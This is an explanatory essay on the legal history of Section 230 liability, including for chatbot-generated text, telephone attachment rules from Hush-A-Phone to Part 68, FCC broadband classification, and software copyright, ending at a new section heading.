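The first appeals court to interpret the section had to decide whether a service was liable for a harmful post it knew about. On 25 April 1995, six days after the Oklahoma City bombing, someone used an AOL bulletin board to advertise T-shirts with tasteless slogans about the attack. Buyers were to call "Ken" at the Seattle number of Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with the advertisement. Zeran could not change his number because he ran a business from home. He complained to AOL repeatedly, but new advertisements appeared, and by 30 April he was getting an abusive call about every two minutes. A radio announcer in Oklahoma City then read the message on air and urged listeners to call.

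Zeran sued AOL in April 1996, two months after Section 230 became law. He accepted that AOL was not a publisher but argued that it was a distributor that knew about the posts. The federal appeals court for Virginia and four neighbouring states rejected this argument in November 1997. Wilkinson (1997) reasoned in *Zeran v. America Online* that a distributor is one kind of publisher, so Section 230 protected AOL whether or not it knew about the posts.

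He also thought that liability based on notice would defeat the statute's purpose. A service would have to investigate every complaint and make a quick legal judgment. It could be sued for leaving a post up but not for taking it down, so it would tend to delete whatever anyone complained about. Services would also have reason to stop looking for bad posts, because looking would give them the knowledge that made them liable.

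Courts in other regions did not have to agree, but most did. *Section 230* (2024), a Congressional Research Service report, lists nine other federal appeals courts that took the same broad approach. State courts followed too. In *Barrett v. Rosenthal*, the California Supreme Court overturned a lower court's decision to allow a distributor claim against a woman who had reposted someone else's article. Wilkinson's ruling shaped the law because other judges adopted it, whereas Ain's had done so because Congress reacted against it. Wilkinson's answer to the question about distributors has mattered about as much as the statute's wording.

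Rozenshtein argues that the answer was probably wrong. Congress was responding to Ain, who had treated publishers and distributors as separate categories, so it may well have used "publisher" as he did. Wilkinson also wrote that Congress wanted to minimize government interference, yet the same law made it a crime to send indecent material to minors. Justice Clarence Thomas notes that other parts of that law punished people who *knowingly* displayed such material to children, which makes it less likely that Congress meant to abolish liability based on knowledge.

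On the other side, Cox and Wyden have both said that Wilkinson read their text correctly. But their later recollections are weak evidence of how the other members who voted for it understood it, and the House debate does not settle the question. Cox described the CompuServe decision with approval but left out that CompuServe would have been liable if it had known about the statements. Nobody in the debate mentioned a service that left a post up after receiving a complaint, which is what happened in Zeran's case.

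The practical argument for Wilkinson's reading is stronger. Liability based on notice would let anyone who disliked a post threaten to sue the service that carried it, and deleting the post would usually be the cheapest response. Rozenshtein accepts that services would take down much lawful material. He doubts that they would stop moderating, because an unmoderated service would drive users away. But he concedes that the cost of lawsuits would fall hardest on small companies.

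### Limits and recommendations

Later courts limited Section 230's protection without abandoning *Zeran*. In 2021 the federal appeals court for the western states let a suit proceed over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed and allegedly encouraged reckless driving. The claim concerned the product's design, and Snap could have changed the filter without altering anyone's posts. In 2022 Wilkinson's own court held that Section 230 applies only when a claim depends on something improper in the content, such as a false statement. Several courts elsewhere declined to follow that decision. Congress has amended the section twice. In 1998 it required services to tell customers about parental controls, and in 2018 it added an exception for sex trafficking.

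Congress had little reason in 1996 to consider whether recommending content counts as publishing it, a question that recommendation algorithms later raised. In *Gonzalez v. Google*, the family of Nohemi Gonzalez, a student killed in the 2015 Paris attacks, argued that YouTube had helped Islamic State by recommending its videos. Google replied that choosing what to show people is part of publishing. At the Supreme Court hearing in 2023, several justices said they were confused. The Court avoided the question by ruling in a companion case, *Twitter v. Taamneh*, that claims like the family's failed under the anti-terrorism law anyway.

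A federal appeals court in Philadelphia took up the question in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024). TikTok's algorithm had shown ten-year-old Nylah Anderson a video of a "blackout challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out, and she died trying it. The court held that TikTok's recommendations were its own speech, so Section 230 did not protect them. It relied on a Supreme Court decision from earlier that summer that treated a platform's selection of posts as expression protected by the First Amendment. The ruling partly revived Ain's reasoning, since selecting content again made a company more responsible for it. In February 2025 Wilkinson's court disagreed in *M.P. v. Meta*, a suit over the 2015 shooting at a Charleston church, and held that Section 230 protected Facebook's algorithm.

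The Supreme Court often steps in when appeals courts disagree, but much now depends on *Zeran*. Rozenshtein argues that courts built up an "interpretive debt" by dismissing so many cases under Section 230 that they never worked out how ordinary liability law should apply online. If the Supreme Court narrowed the section, lower courts would have to do that work all at once, and companies worried about liability would meanwhile delete lawful posts. At the *Gonzalez* hearing, Justice Brett Kavanaugh worried about economic disruption and suggested leaving any change to Congress. But Congress tends to act when powerful groups press it to, and the largest platforms favor the current law.

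Many legislators want to limit or end the immunity that Section 230 gives online platforms. *Liability for Algorithmic Recommendations* (Holmes, 2023) describes bills that would limit the protection for recommendations. In 2024 the leaders of the House committee responsible for Section 230 proposed ending it on 31 December 2025. They hoped the deadline would force a negotiation, but the date passed with the section still in force. The Milken Institute's *Tech Regulation Digest* said federal reform was still in its early stages in 2025, and Fox News has reported that members of both parties want to remove the immunity.

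### Text that a chatbot generates

A company that runs a chatbot can use Section 230 as a defence only if the claim concerns information that someone else provided. If a user asks about a neighbour and the chatbot invents a criminal conviction, the company looks responsible at least "in part", because nobody else wrote the accusation. The company has a better defence if the chatbot accurately quotes a false newspaper article, because the words came from the newspaper. Summaries are harder to judge because a chatbot can create a false impression from facts that someone else provided, for example by condensing a report of a trial and leaving out the acquittal.

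The company might reply that everything a model writes derives from its training text and the user's prompt. It might also cite the statute's definition of a protected software provider, which includes makers of tools that "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content". That definition helps show that the section covers the company's kind of service, but it does not turn the company's own words into someone else's. At the *Gonzalez* hearing, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-written poetry or polemics would go beyond those activities and fall outside the protection. His remark is not binding, but it fits the usual understanding that the section does not protect companies that create illegal content or help to create it (EFF, 2025).

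No federal appeals court appears to have decided the question, and defendants do not always raise Section 230 as a defense. The companies in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a teenager's suicide, did not rely on it when they first asked the judge to dismiss the case.

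## Telephone attachments: a principle from a small case applied to data networks

Congress overrode the Prodigy ruling within nine months, but it passed no statute in response to the Hush-A-Phone ruling of 1956, which changed very little for more than a decade. The ruling became influential because the FCC later applied one line of its reasoning to a radio device, then to telephones of every kind and to the modems that connected home computers to the internet.

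AT&T and its associated companies, known together as the Bell System, ran most of the American telephone network and rented out the telephones. They had to file *tariffs*, documents that set out their prices and terms of service, with the FCC. The Bell tariffs banned "foreign attachments", meaning anything connected to a telephone that the telephone company had not supplied. The ban was older than the FCC. It appeared in customers' contracts as early as 1899 and in Bell's tariffs from 1913, according to Tran's *The Myth of Hush-A-Phone v. United States*.

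The Hush-A-Phone's maker had sold about 125,000 of its privacy cups since 1921, but most fitted an obsolete pedestal telephone. In early 1950 about 40,000 were still in use, roughly one for every 880 of Bell's 35.3 million telephones. When Bell found a customer using one, it asked them to remove it and could cut off their service if they refused. Bell also warned sellers, and some distributors dropped the product.

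### The Hush-A-Phone case

The Hush-A-Phone Corporation and its president, Harry Tuttle, started the case in December 1948 with a complaint asking the FCC to stop Bell from interfering with their sales and to make Bell change its tariffs. Tran shows that popular accounts are wrong when they say AT&T sued the company or asked the FCC to ban the device. AT&T needed to do neither, because its tariffs already contained the ban.

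The FCC held hearings in January 1950 and proposed in February 1951 to dismiss the complaint. It heard oral argument that November, then took more than four years to reach essentially the same decision, and the ban stayed in force throughout.

The FCC accepted that the cup did not physically harm Bell's equipment and made little difference to clarity in ordinary use. But when a speaker pressed it against the face for full privacy, the listener heard a fainter and somewhat distorted voice, with a loss of up to 13 decibels, or about 95% of the sound power. The FCC called this a "public detriment" that outweighed the benefit of privacy, and it dismissed the complaint in December 1955.

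Hush-A-Phone appealed to the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, and won unanimously. In *Hush-a-phone Corporation v. United States of America* (1956), Judge David Bazelon wrote for the court that the muffled sound affected only the two people on the call. Bell had conceded that customers could seek the same privacy by cupping a hand around the mouthpiece, which distorted the voice at least as much. The court found it "neither just nor reasonable" to allow the hand but forbid the cup, which left the hand free to write. It held that customers had a right to use their telephones "in ways which are privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental".

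In a footnote, Bazelon also criticised the rules that applied before the FCC made a decision. Bell could sell its own equipment until the FCC told it to stop, but competitors needed the FCC's permission before they could sell theirs, so delay favoured Bell. He called this "inherently unfair" but did not rule on it, so the remark was not binding.

### AT&T's narrow tariff

The court sent the case back to the FCC, which read the ruling broadly. In February 1957 the FCC ordered Bell to drop any ban on the Hush-A-Phone "or any other device" that did not harm Bell's employees, its equipment, other users or the running of the system. On this reading, the old tariff was at fault because it banned harmless devices along with harmful ones.

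AT&T's new tariff, filed that April, allowed customers to use devices for their own convenience, except those that needed a direct electrical connection to the network or linked a telephone line to another communications line. Hush-A-Phone had won the right to sell its cup, but the tariff still barred most equipment more complicated than that. In May the FCC announced that it had "elected to permit" the tariff, and over the next decade it cited the restrictions to people who asked about attachments, without questioning whether they were lawful.

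### Carterfone

In 1959 Thomas Carter of Dallas began selling the Carterfone, which let a telephone caller speak by two-way radio to someone working on a ranch or an oil field. An operator at the radio's base station placed the telephone handset in the Carterfone's cradle, and a circuit switched the radio transmitter on when the caller spoke and off when the caller stopped. The device picked up the call through the handset and was not wired into the telephone line, but it broke the 1957 tariff because it joined the network to a private radio system. Carter had sold about 3,500 by the end of 1966.

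Bell warned customers that they faced penalties for using the Carterfone, and Carter sued under antitrust law. The judge asked the FCC to decide first whether the tariff was lawful. An FCC hearing examiner found the device harmless and thought a future ban on it would be unreasonable. But he would have kept the general ban on attachments because he feared "serious harm to the heart of the nation's communications network".

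The commissioners went further. The FCC's *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* (1968) held that there was "no material distinction" for this purpose between the Carterfone and the Hush-A-Phone. It struck out the restrictions so that makers of other devices would not each have to bring a case.

AT&T had argued that it could not take responsibility for the network unless it controlled every part. It also warned that outside manufacturers would resist improvements that made their products obsolete. The FCC replied that the telephone companies could still exclude harmful devices and set reasonable technical standards. It added that if the companies improved the network, owners of incompatible equipment would have to modify it or stop using it.

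The 1956 ruling alone was clearly not enough to produce this decision. The FCC wrote that it would have reached the same result "even if not compelled by" the earlier case, and it had tolerated AT&T's restrictions for eleven years. Blevins (2016), in *The FCC and the “Pre-Internet”*, points to the computer industry. In 1966 the FCC had asked for comments on computers and the telephone network, and less than a year before the Carterfone decision, companies began sending in complaints about the attachment rules. Blevins thinks these complaints probably influenced the outcome, although the decision does not mention them. The FCC now had a reason to open the network, and a principle for doing so from *Hush-A-Phone*.

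### Part 68 and the modem

The FCC had invited the telephone companies to propose new tariffs, and AT&T again wrote restrictive ones. Customers could attach their own equipment, but only through a protective device leased from the telephone company. History of Computer Communications' *AT&T and Computer Inquiry I 1970-1971* records complaints that these devices were expensive and slow to install, and that their specifications kept changing.

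AT&T's concern about safety had some basis. In 1970 a National Academy of Sciences report to the FCC found that uncontrolled connections could injure people and damage property or the network. It concluded that either protective devices or a programme of standards and enforced certification would deal with the danger. The consulting firm Dittberner Associates then advised the FCC that manufacturers could easily build the protection into their own products.

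In 1975 the FCC chose certification, in rules known as Part 68. Once a manufacturer had registered equipment that met the published technical limits, customers could connect it without the telephone company's permission. The rules also standardised plugs and sockets, including the RJ11 telephone jack. Some state regulators kept enforcing the old restrictions until a federal appeals court sided with the FCC in 1976 and 1977, nearly three decades after Tuttle's complaint. The legal scholar Kevin Werbach, whom Blevins quotes, regards Part 68, not *Carterfone*, as the true beginning of open connection to the telephone network.

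Part 68 mattered to computer users because of the modem, which converts a computer's digital signals into tones a telephone line can carry, and incoming tones back into data. In the mid-1960s, customers on the public network had to lease modems from the telephone company. Blevins reports that these cost more than independent models and worked less well, because one general-purpose design had to serve everyone. *Carterfone* let customers buy modems from other companies, but they still needed AT&T's protective device. Part 68 let them plug a registered modem directly into the wall.

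By 1979, according to a trade association, hundreds of companies made modems, terminals and similar equipment. These companies had good reason to defend the rules that let them sell it. Blevins describes a cycle in which easier entry produced more companies, which then lobbied for stronger protection of competition. AT&T tried to stop this cycle in 1976 by lobbying for a bill that, according to Tran, would have reversed *Carterfone* and even *Hush-A-Phone*, but Congress did not pass it.

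### Basic and enhanced services

The attachment rules settled what customers could connect to the network, but not how the FCC should treat the services they reached through it. In the 1960s, companies began offering remote access to large computers over telephone lines. Telephone companies were *common carriers*, which had to serve the public at reasonable and non-discriminatory rates under the FCC's supervision. Nobody had regulated data processing this way. The FCC therefore had to decide how to classify the new services, as courts and officials did when they fitted software into copyright law.

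The FCC worked on the problem in a series of proceedings called the Computer Inquiries. The first began in 1966 and ended in 1971 with a vote of four to three. The FCC decided to regulate communications but not data processing, and to judge mixed services case by case according to their main purpose. It counted switching messages between customers as communications. History of Computer Communications notes that under this rule, Arpanet, the government research network from which the internet grew, would have had to operate as a common carrier if it had sold its service to the public.

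Cheaper microprocessors soon blurred the distinction, because terminals that had only sent and received data could now process it too. The FCC ended its second inquiry in 1980 by adopting a simpler distinction. As Cannon explains in *Where Internet Service Providers and Telephone Companies Compete*, a *basic* service, such as an ordinary telephone call, only transmits the customer's information, without altering it. An *enhanced* service, such as voicemail, does more, for example by processing the information or letting the customer retrieve something from storage.

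The FCC regulated basic services but not enhanced ones. It worried that telephone companies would use their control of the lines to take over the new market for enhanced services. It therefore required any company that sold enhanced services over its own lines to sell the underlying transmission to competitors on the same terms it gave its own operation.

In 1983 the FCC made another decision that later helped internet providers. Long-distance companies paid local telephone companies an *access charge* for every minute of a call, at both ends. Enhanced services also used local lines for interstate traffic, but the FCC exempted them from the charge. It treated them as ordinary business customers, who paid a flat monthly rate for each line and nothing per minute for incoming calls. In the late 1990s, when unlimited dial-up internet access cost about $20 a month, a hypothetical access charge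 of one cent a minute would have added $18 for a customer who spent 30 hours a month online.

Oxman (1999), in *The FCC and the Unregulation of the Internet*, reports that the United Kingdom had no comparable arrangement for its customers. Even when British internet providers charged a flat fee, their customers also paid by the minute for the local call. American providers took in more than $15 billion in 1998, compared with $4 billion for all of Europe. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the exemption, which applied to what providers paid, not what their customers paid for calls. Most Americans also had flat-rate local calling, and British providers paid far more for leased lines.

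### What the rules contributed to the internet

Oxman, who worked for the FCC, argued that without Part 68 the internet probably could not have developed. Robert Cannon, another FCC lawyer, concluded more cautiously in *The Legacy of the Federal Communications Commission's Computer Inquiries* (2003) that the agency may not have "invented the Internet" but had certainly contributed to its success.

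Blevins argues that the Computer Inquiries get too much credit. The 1980 rules came after a decade of rapid growth in data services, and the FCC left all enhanced services unregulated only after its attempts to divide them had failed. The 1971 rules mostly confirmed existing practice. A 1956 settlement with the Justice Department already kept AT&T out of data processing. In six years, the FCC applied the 1971 rules in only two cases, both involving established carriers.

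On this account, decisions that exposed AT&T to competition did more. In 1969 the FCC allowed a new company, MCI, to sell private lines between Chicago and St. Louis, and in 1976 it let customers share and resell lines. The first inquiry helped less directly, by collecting thousands of pages of complaints that the FCC and AT&T's competitors then used in other cases. It also put pressure on AT&T, which in 1970 cut its minimum charge for a call from three minutes to one. That helped computer users, who often sent data in bursts of only a few seconds.

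Blevins considers *Carterfone* and Part 68 to be among the important decisions, but they explain how American households got online much better than they explain the invention of the network and its protocols. Arpanet began in 1969 with government money and leased lines, to which Bell generally let customers attach their own equipment. Households had only the public network, so the attachment rules and the access-charge exemption help to explain why so many Americans could get online cheaply in the 1990s, once computers had become affordable and the web had given people a reason to use them.

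Oxman's stronger claim, that the internet might not have developed at all, is also hard to support, because AT&T could still have supplied modems itself if it had kept control of attachments. The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain, quoted by Tran, argues more plausibly that data services would then have developed only at AT&T's discretion and pace.

### From dial-up to broadband

In 1996 Congress wrote the FCC's distinction into the Telecommunications Act, which also contained Section 230. Basic services became *telecommunications services*, which transmit the user's information "without change in the form or content". Enhanced services became *information services*, which offer a capability for "acquiring, storing, transforming, processing" or otherwise handling information via telecommunications. The Act treats a company as a common carrier only for the telecommunications services it provides.

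These categories suited dial-up, because a customer usually bought a telephone line from one company and internet access from another. Broadband companies generally sell the two together. In 2002 the FCC decided that cable broadband was a single information service with no separate telecommunications service. The Supreme Court upheld that decision in *Brand X* in 2005, because it found the statute ambiguous and the FCC's reading reasonable.

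Later that year the FCC extended the same treatment to broadband over telephone lines. This was a significant change because in 1998, as Oxman recorded, the FCC had classified the transmission part of that service as telecommunications. That classification kept the line under common-carrier rules, even though the internet access sold over it was unregulated.

The FCC had created the unregulated category on the assumption that the network underneath would stay regulated. As Blevins puts it, the FCC "deregulated the cars, but continued regulating the roads". He found nobody in the first inquiry, not even a telephone company, who had proposed deregulating transmission. After 2005 the category covered transmission too.

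One argument for letting it do so came from the Free State Foundation (2009), a think tank that favours free markets, which wrote that broadband providers no longer had the dominant market power that had worried the FCC during the Computer Inquiries. If so, there was less reason to regulate transmission. But the 1996 definitions depend on what a service does with information, not on market power. The FCC had devised that test when almost every customer relied on one telephone company.

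The dispute became more heated when the FCC tried to impose net neutrality rules, which stop broadband companies from blocking or slowing particular websites. Courts had held that the FCC could impose such rules only on common carriers, so in 2015 it reclassified broadband as a telecommunications service. It reversed itself in 2018 and again in 2024, each time after a new president took office. The D.C. Circuit upheld both the 2015 and the 2018 decisions under the *Chevron* doctrine, which told courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute.

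The Supreme Court abandoned that doctrine in June 2024. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, therefore interpreted the statute for itself in *In re MCP No. 185* (January 2025). It held that broadband companies offer only an information service, and it set aside the 2024 rules. A judicial panel had sent challenges from several regions to this court, so its judgment ended the rules nationwide.

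The opinion begins with Congress's finding in Section 230 that the internet had flourished "with a minimum of government regulation". That describes fairly well how websites and internet providers were treated, but it leaves out Part 68 and the duty to sell transmission to competitors. In *The Federal Computer Commission*, Werbach rejects the similar belief that the computer industry thrives without regulation, and points out that FCC rules have affected every personal computer ever made.

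Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that had filed a brief in the case, called the decision "a major setback for consumers, competition, and the Open Internet" in *Sixth Circuit Ruling on FCC Authority Threatens Consumer Protections and Open Internet*. Before the ruling, the FCC could change the classification itself, and it had done so three times in nine years. New commissioners can no longer change it unless the Supreme Court or another appeals court reads the statute differently. According to Inside Global Tech's *Sixth Circuit Strikes Down FCC Net Neutrality Rules* (2025), the FCC will generally have no direct role in regulating home or mobile broadband unless Congress acts.

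## Software copyright: a new product placed in an old legal category

The FCC kept reclassifying broadband, but American law has treated computer programs as a kind of literary work since 1964, when the US Copyright Office classified them as books. One company's reel of tape and two short programs submitted by a law student led to that decision. Thirty years later, a trade treaty required its members to treat programs as literary works too.

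### The 1964 registrations

In November 1961 North American Aviation, an aircraft manufacturer, sent the Copyright Office a magnetic tape containing a computer program and asked to register a copyright in it. The application was still pending in April 1964, when John Banzhaf, a student at Columbia Law School, submitted two short programs of his own, one on tape and the other printed in a student newspaper. According to Mostly IP History's *Fifty-Five Years of Software Copyright* (2019), the newspaper program did the most to make the Office act, because a contribution to a newspaper would ordinarily qualify for copyright.

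Banzhaf applied to make the Office acknowledge publicly that programs could have copyright, not to protect the programs themselves, as he explained in *Copyrighted Computer Programs* (1965). His applications were in effect a test case, brought before an agency instead of a court. Before they succeeded, the Office had already registered three programs from General Dynamics, starting in February 1963 with one for nuclear physics calculations, but those registrations had not produced a general policy.

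The Copyright Office had to decide whether a program was the "writing of an author", as the Constitution requires, and whether a tape or a deck of punched cards was a "copy" of it. Two Supreme Court decisions gave it reason to doubt both. In *Baker v. Selden* (1879), the Court held that the copyright in a book about a bookkeeping system protected the author's explanation but not the system, and a program could be seen as a system for operating a machine. In *White-Smith v. Apollo* (1908), the Court held that a piano roll was not a copy of the music, partly because people could not read it. It treated the roll as part of a machine, and a punched card looked much like a piano roll.

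On 19 May 1964 the Office announced that it would register programs anyway. It called both points "doubtful questions" and applied its *rule of doubt*, a policy of giving applicants the benefit of the doubt where it could. A program had to meet three conditions:

- It contained enough original authorship.
- Its owner had published it with a copyright notice.
- The owner deposited a version that people could read, such as a full printout.

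The Office then registered Banzhaf's programs and North American's, but for another eight years it refused to register sound recordings, citing the piano-roll case.

Registration settled little in law. Banzhaf pointed out that the Office registered claims to copyright rather than granting copyrights, and that a court could still reject a registered claim. Nelson's *The Copyrightability of Computer Programs*, a prize-winning student essay from 1965, concluded that the Office was leaving the final answer to the courts. The officials drafting a new copyright statute were doing the same. CONTU's *Final Report* records that when a lawyer asked at a meeting in August 1964 whether programs were "copyrighted works", the head of the Office replied that the draft deliberately avoided mentioning computers so that courts could interpret general language.

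The courts never settled whether programs could be copyrighted under the old statute. Patry (2003), in *Copyright and Computer Programs*, found that nobody challenged the Copyright Office's practice of registering them before a new act replaced that statute in 1978. Few companies had registered any. By January 1977 the Office had registered 1,205 programs, 971 of them from IBM and Burroughs, while programmers were writing about a million a year. Submitting a full printout would have exposed a company's trade secrets, and most programs had so few users that a contract could protect them.

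### The CONTU commission

The 1964 practice nevertheless affected what Congress thought the law already was. The House and Senate committee reports on the Copyright Act of 1976 listed programs among works "considered copyrightable from the outset without the need of new legislation". Hersey observed in *Dissent of Commissioner Hersey* that the only earlier authority for this view was the Office's announcement, which had expressed doubt about whether programs were copyrightable.

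Congress had still not decided how copyright should apply when people used works in computers, so it kept the law on that subject as it stood at the end of 1977 and waited for advice from the National Commission on New Technological Uses of Copyrighted Works (CONTU). Senators had proposed such a commission in 1967 so that arguments about computers would not delay the rest of the new act. CONTU heard more than 100 witnesses, according to *Testimony of Arthur J. Levine Before the House of Representatives*.

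In July 1978 the majority recommended that Congress confirm copyright in programs and end the freeze. Anyone who rightfully possessed a program would be allowed to make the copies needed to run it and back it up. The majority stressed that programs were written texts and that copyright had already expanded to cover photographs, films and sound recordings. It also thought other existing laws suited software less well. Trade secrecy protects information only while it stays secret, which is hard to ensure for a product sold to the public, and the Supreme Court had cast doubt on software patents.

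Samuelson (2012) points out in *The Uneasy Case for Software Copyrights Revisited* that CONTU did not consider a new right designed for software. Arthur Miller, the law professor who chaired its software subcommittee, had told a Senate hearing in 1967 that programs were functional items, quite unlike books or plays, but by 1978 he was recommending copyright for them.

John Hersey, a novelist on the commission, disagreed. Programmers write *source code*, which people can read, and a computer translates it into *object code*, the instructions the machine carries out. Hersey accepted copyright in the written stages but argued that object code was a machine part. He compared it to a cam, a shaped piece of metal that can make a drill advance, pause to clear chips and withdraw. A cam embodies a series of instructions but isn't considered a literary work.

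Hersey also argued that the industry did not need copyright. CONTU had heard of no software theft that other laws could not deal with. A survey it had paid for, mostly of smaller independent producers, found copyright "of monumental insignificance to the industry". The pressure for copyright came largely from big manufacturers, and Hersey predicted that they would add it to trade secrecy without giving up any secrets.

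In *The Uneasy Case for Copyright* (1970), Stephen Breyer, then a law professor and later a Supreme Court justice, had already called extending copyright to software unnecessary and harmful. He noted that manufacturers recovered the cost of basic software by selling computers, while other producers charged for customising programs. But he thought the case for copyright would be stronger if independent companies began selling general-purpose programs off the shelf, at low prices, to large numbers of buyers. Personal computers created that market within a few years of CONTU's report. Hersey's evidence was therefore sound for 1978 but a poor guide to the 1980s, although he was right about trade secrets.

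### The 1980 amendment and *Apple v. Franklin*

In December 1980, Congress adopted CONTU's proposals in a bill mainly about patents, after brief testimony on the copyright provisions. The amendment defined a program as instructions that a computer uses "directly or indirectly" to "bring about a certain result". It ended any doubt that programs as a class could be copyrighted.

Congress also changed CONTU's wording without explaining why. CONTU had wanted to let any "rightful possessor" of a program copy it to run it, but the statute gave that right only to an "owner". In 1993 a federal appeals court said that customers who licensed software were not owners. Because companies usually license software rather than sell it, the change potentially excluded most users from the protection CONTU had designed for them. Congress partly addressed this in 1998 by allowing the copying that occurs when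 someone switches on a computer to repair it, according to Digital Law Online's *The History Of Software Copyright*.

Courts still had to settle the question raised by piano rolls, whether copyright covered a form that only a machine could read. In 1979 a trial judge in Chicago compared source code to an architect's plans and object code to the finished house, and found that only the plans had copyright. The appeals court affirmed the result on other grounds. The distinction had become commercially important because companies usually sold the public only object code.

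Franklin Computer copied Apple's operating system so that the computers it sold could run software written for the Apple II. When Apple sued, Franklin argued, among other things, that exact copying was the only way to make its computers compatible. The federal appeals court in Philadelphia ruled for Apple in 1983. It relied on the 1980 definition, reasoning that a computer can use only object code "directly". It dismissed compatibility as "a commercial and competitive objective" that did not affect whether Apple had a copyright.

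Later decisions uniformly upheld copyright in programs, whether in source or object code, on paper or on a chip. The U.S. Copyright Office's early doubts had largely disappeared. Under *Compendium II* (1984), its manual for examiners, the rule of doubt applied only to owners who deposited object code alone, because examiners could not read it.

Most of the 1964 conditions disappeared too. The 1976 Act protected unpublished works, and owners could deposit just the first and last 25 pages of a program instead of a full printout. They could also ask to black out parts that contained trade secrets. The Office had originally accepted programs on terms that made their text public, but programs kept their classification after those terms were gone.

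### The alternatives

Patents were not a realistic alternative in the 1960s and 1970s because the Patent Office refused to grant them for programs as such, a policy it later reversed. Trade secrecy worked well for software with few customers, but it relied on contracts, which bind only the people who sign them. Someone who found a program in the street could do anything with it.

The other possibility was a new right designed for software. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, published model provisions for one in 1978. An observer quoted by Hersey said that nobody at WIPO's meetings made a convincing case that software needed more protection. The most active participants were patent agents and lawyers employed by large computer companies, although the new right was meant mainly for small ones.

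Japan came closer to adopting such a right in the 1980s. Samuelson's *A Case Study on Computer Programs* describes a plan by Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry to protect programs against copying for 15 years. It also included compulsory licences, which would have made owners let others use their programs in some circumstances. American companies saw this as an attempt to appropriate their products. Partly because of American pressure, the Japanese government chose a rival ministry's copyright proposal instead.

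In 1984, the US Congress created a new right that protects the layouts of computer chips for ten years. The Senate wanted to put chips under the Copyright Act, but the House insisted on a separate law and prevailed. Congress was thus willing to design a right for a new technology when it did not already regard that technology as covered by copyright.

"A Manifesto Concerning the Legal Protection of Computer Programs" (1994), by Pamela Samuelson, Randall Davis, Mitchell Kapor and Jerome Reichman, made the fullest case for doing the same for software. They described programs as machines that happen to be made of text. Buyers pay for what a program does, and a competitor can often reproduce its behaviour with different code. Copyright in the text does not prevent this. Extending copyright to the behaviour would give the first company something close to a patent, but for much longer and without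 the tests a patent must pass. In her case study, Samuelson suggested a compromise that would keep full copyright for code and give a program's valuable functional parts a short period of protection.

### Europe and the 1994 treaty

European countries had generally accepted copyright for programs by the late 1980s, but on different terms. France protected software for 25 years, the same term it gave industrial art. German courts protected a program only if it showed more skill than an average programmer would show. Some officials of the European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, wanted a separate software law, but the department that favoured copyright won the argument.

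The European Community's 1991 directive required member states to protect programs as literary works for at least 50 years. It also let competitors *decompile* a program (work back from object code to something readable) when they needed information to make their own software compatible. IBM had lobbied against this exception, while Sun Microsystems had supported it. The directive excluded "ideas" and "principles" from protection but left courts to decide how far this exclusion covered algorithms and interfaces.

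The 1994 TRIPS agreement required members of the World Trade Organization to protect programs, "whether in source or object code", as literary works under the Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty. Copyright had a practical advantage in the negotiations because Berne members already had to protect one another's authors, whereas a new software right would have needed its own treaty. The United States had also chosen copyright for itself and campaigned vigorously for other countries to do the same.

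TRIPS allowed countries to add further protection, so it did not rule out a compromise like Samuelson's. But a country that wanted to replace copyright with a 15-year software right would now have to break the treaty or persuade the other members to change it. Before 1994, its own legislature could have replaced copyright.

### What came with the category

Under the 1976 Act, copyright in a program that employees wrote for a company could last 75 years from publication, and Congress later extended this to 95. Few programs stay on sale for even a quarter of that time. Copyright also arises automatically and requires only a little creativity, whereas a patent applicant has to convince an examiner that an invention is new and not obvious. But copyright gives weaker protection than a patent, because anyone may write a similar program independently.

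The law was less clear on how similar a rival program could be. In *Whelan v. Jaslow* (1986), a dispute over software for running dental laboratories, the same court that had decided *Apple v. Franklin* ruled that copyright protected a program's "structure, sequence, and organization" as well as its code. It treated a program's general purpose as an unprotected idea and nearly everything else as protected expression. Samuelson notes that this gave programs broader protection than novels and plays.

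The federal appeals court in New York took a narrower approach in *Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992). An employee who had moved from Computer Associates to Altai had copied code into one of Altai's products. When Altai found out, it had other programmers rewrite the product without looking at the copied code. Altai had to pay damages for the original version but not for the rewritten one. The court set out a three-step test:

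1. *Abstraction*: the court divides the program into levels, from its overall purpose down to individual instructions.
2. *Filtration*: it removes whatever copyright does not protect, including ideas, material in the public domain, and features dictated by efficiency or compatibility.
3. *Comparison*: it checks whether the defendant copied a substantial part of what remains.

Many other courts adopted the test. Compatibility had not helped Franklin, but now it could limit what a copyright covered.

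Copyright in software interfaces remained contested. Armstrong (2018), in *Symbols, Systems, and Software as Intellectual Property*, wrote that recent court decisions had unsettled the view that software copyright was fairly limited. In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), Oracle had sued Google for copying about 11,500 lines of code from the Java programming platform into its Android phone system. The lines let programmers call up ready-made functions with commands they already knew. The Supreme Court assumed, without deciding, that copyright covered the lines, and held by six votes to two that Google's copying was fair use.

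Breyer wrote the opinion, half a century after his article, and stressed that programs are functional. Justice Clarence Thomas dissented, pointing out that the 1980 definition covers instructions used "indirectly" as well as directly, and argued that Congress had already chosen to protect code like this. Courts have thus limited the effects of the classification without undoing it. Patry still calls software copyright a failed experiment. He thinks the requirement that a program "bring about a certain result" is hard to reconcile with copyright's exclusion of processes and methods of operation.

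### Would software copyright have come anyway?

Banzhaf was probably not essential. North American's application had been waiting since 1961, so the Office would have had to answer the same questions without him. A refusal by the Office could have made more difference, but by the early 1980s companies were selling the public programs that anyone could copy cheaply, and they would have wanted protection anyway.

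Demand for copyright explains the earlier steps less well. Only about 200 programs were registered in the first five years. Samuelson reports that annual sales of software products rose from about $440 million in 1970 to $6.1 billion in 1980, before the courts had settled whether copyright protected object code. She believes that copyright later contributed to the industry's growth, along with other factors. In the 1970s, lawmakers were mostly confirming an existing practice that few companies used.

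The Office's decision therefore probably had more effect on the kind of protection that programs received than on whether they received any. Even this is uncertain, because Congress treated the two closest comparisons differently. The Office refused to register sound recordings until Congress changed the law to put them under copyright. Chip layouts, which had no comparable history of registration, got a separate law. Programs were easy to copy, like recordings, and functional, like chips. If the Office had rejected Banzhaf's application, Congress might have followed either example, but it would have had to choose without a committee report describing programs as already covered.

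## Licence terms and web conventions: private rules that became standard

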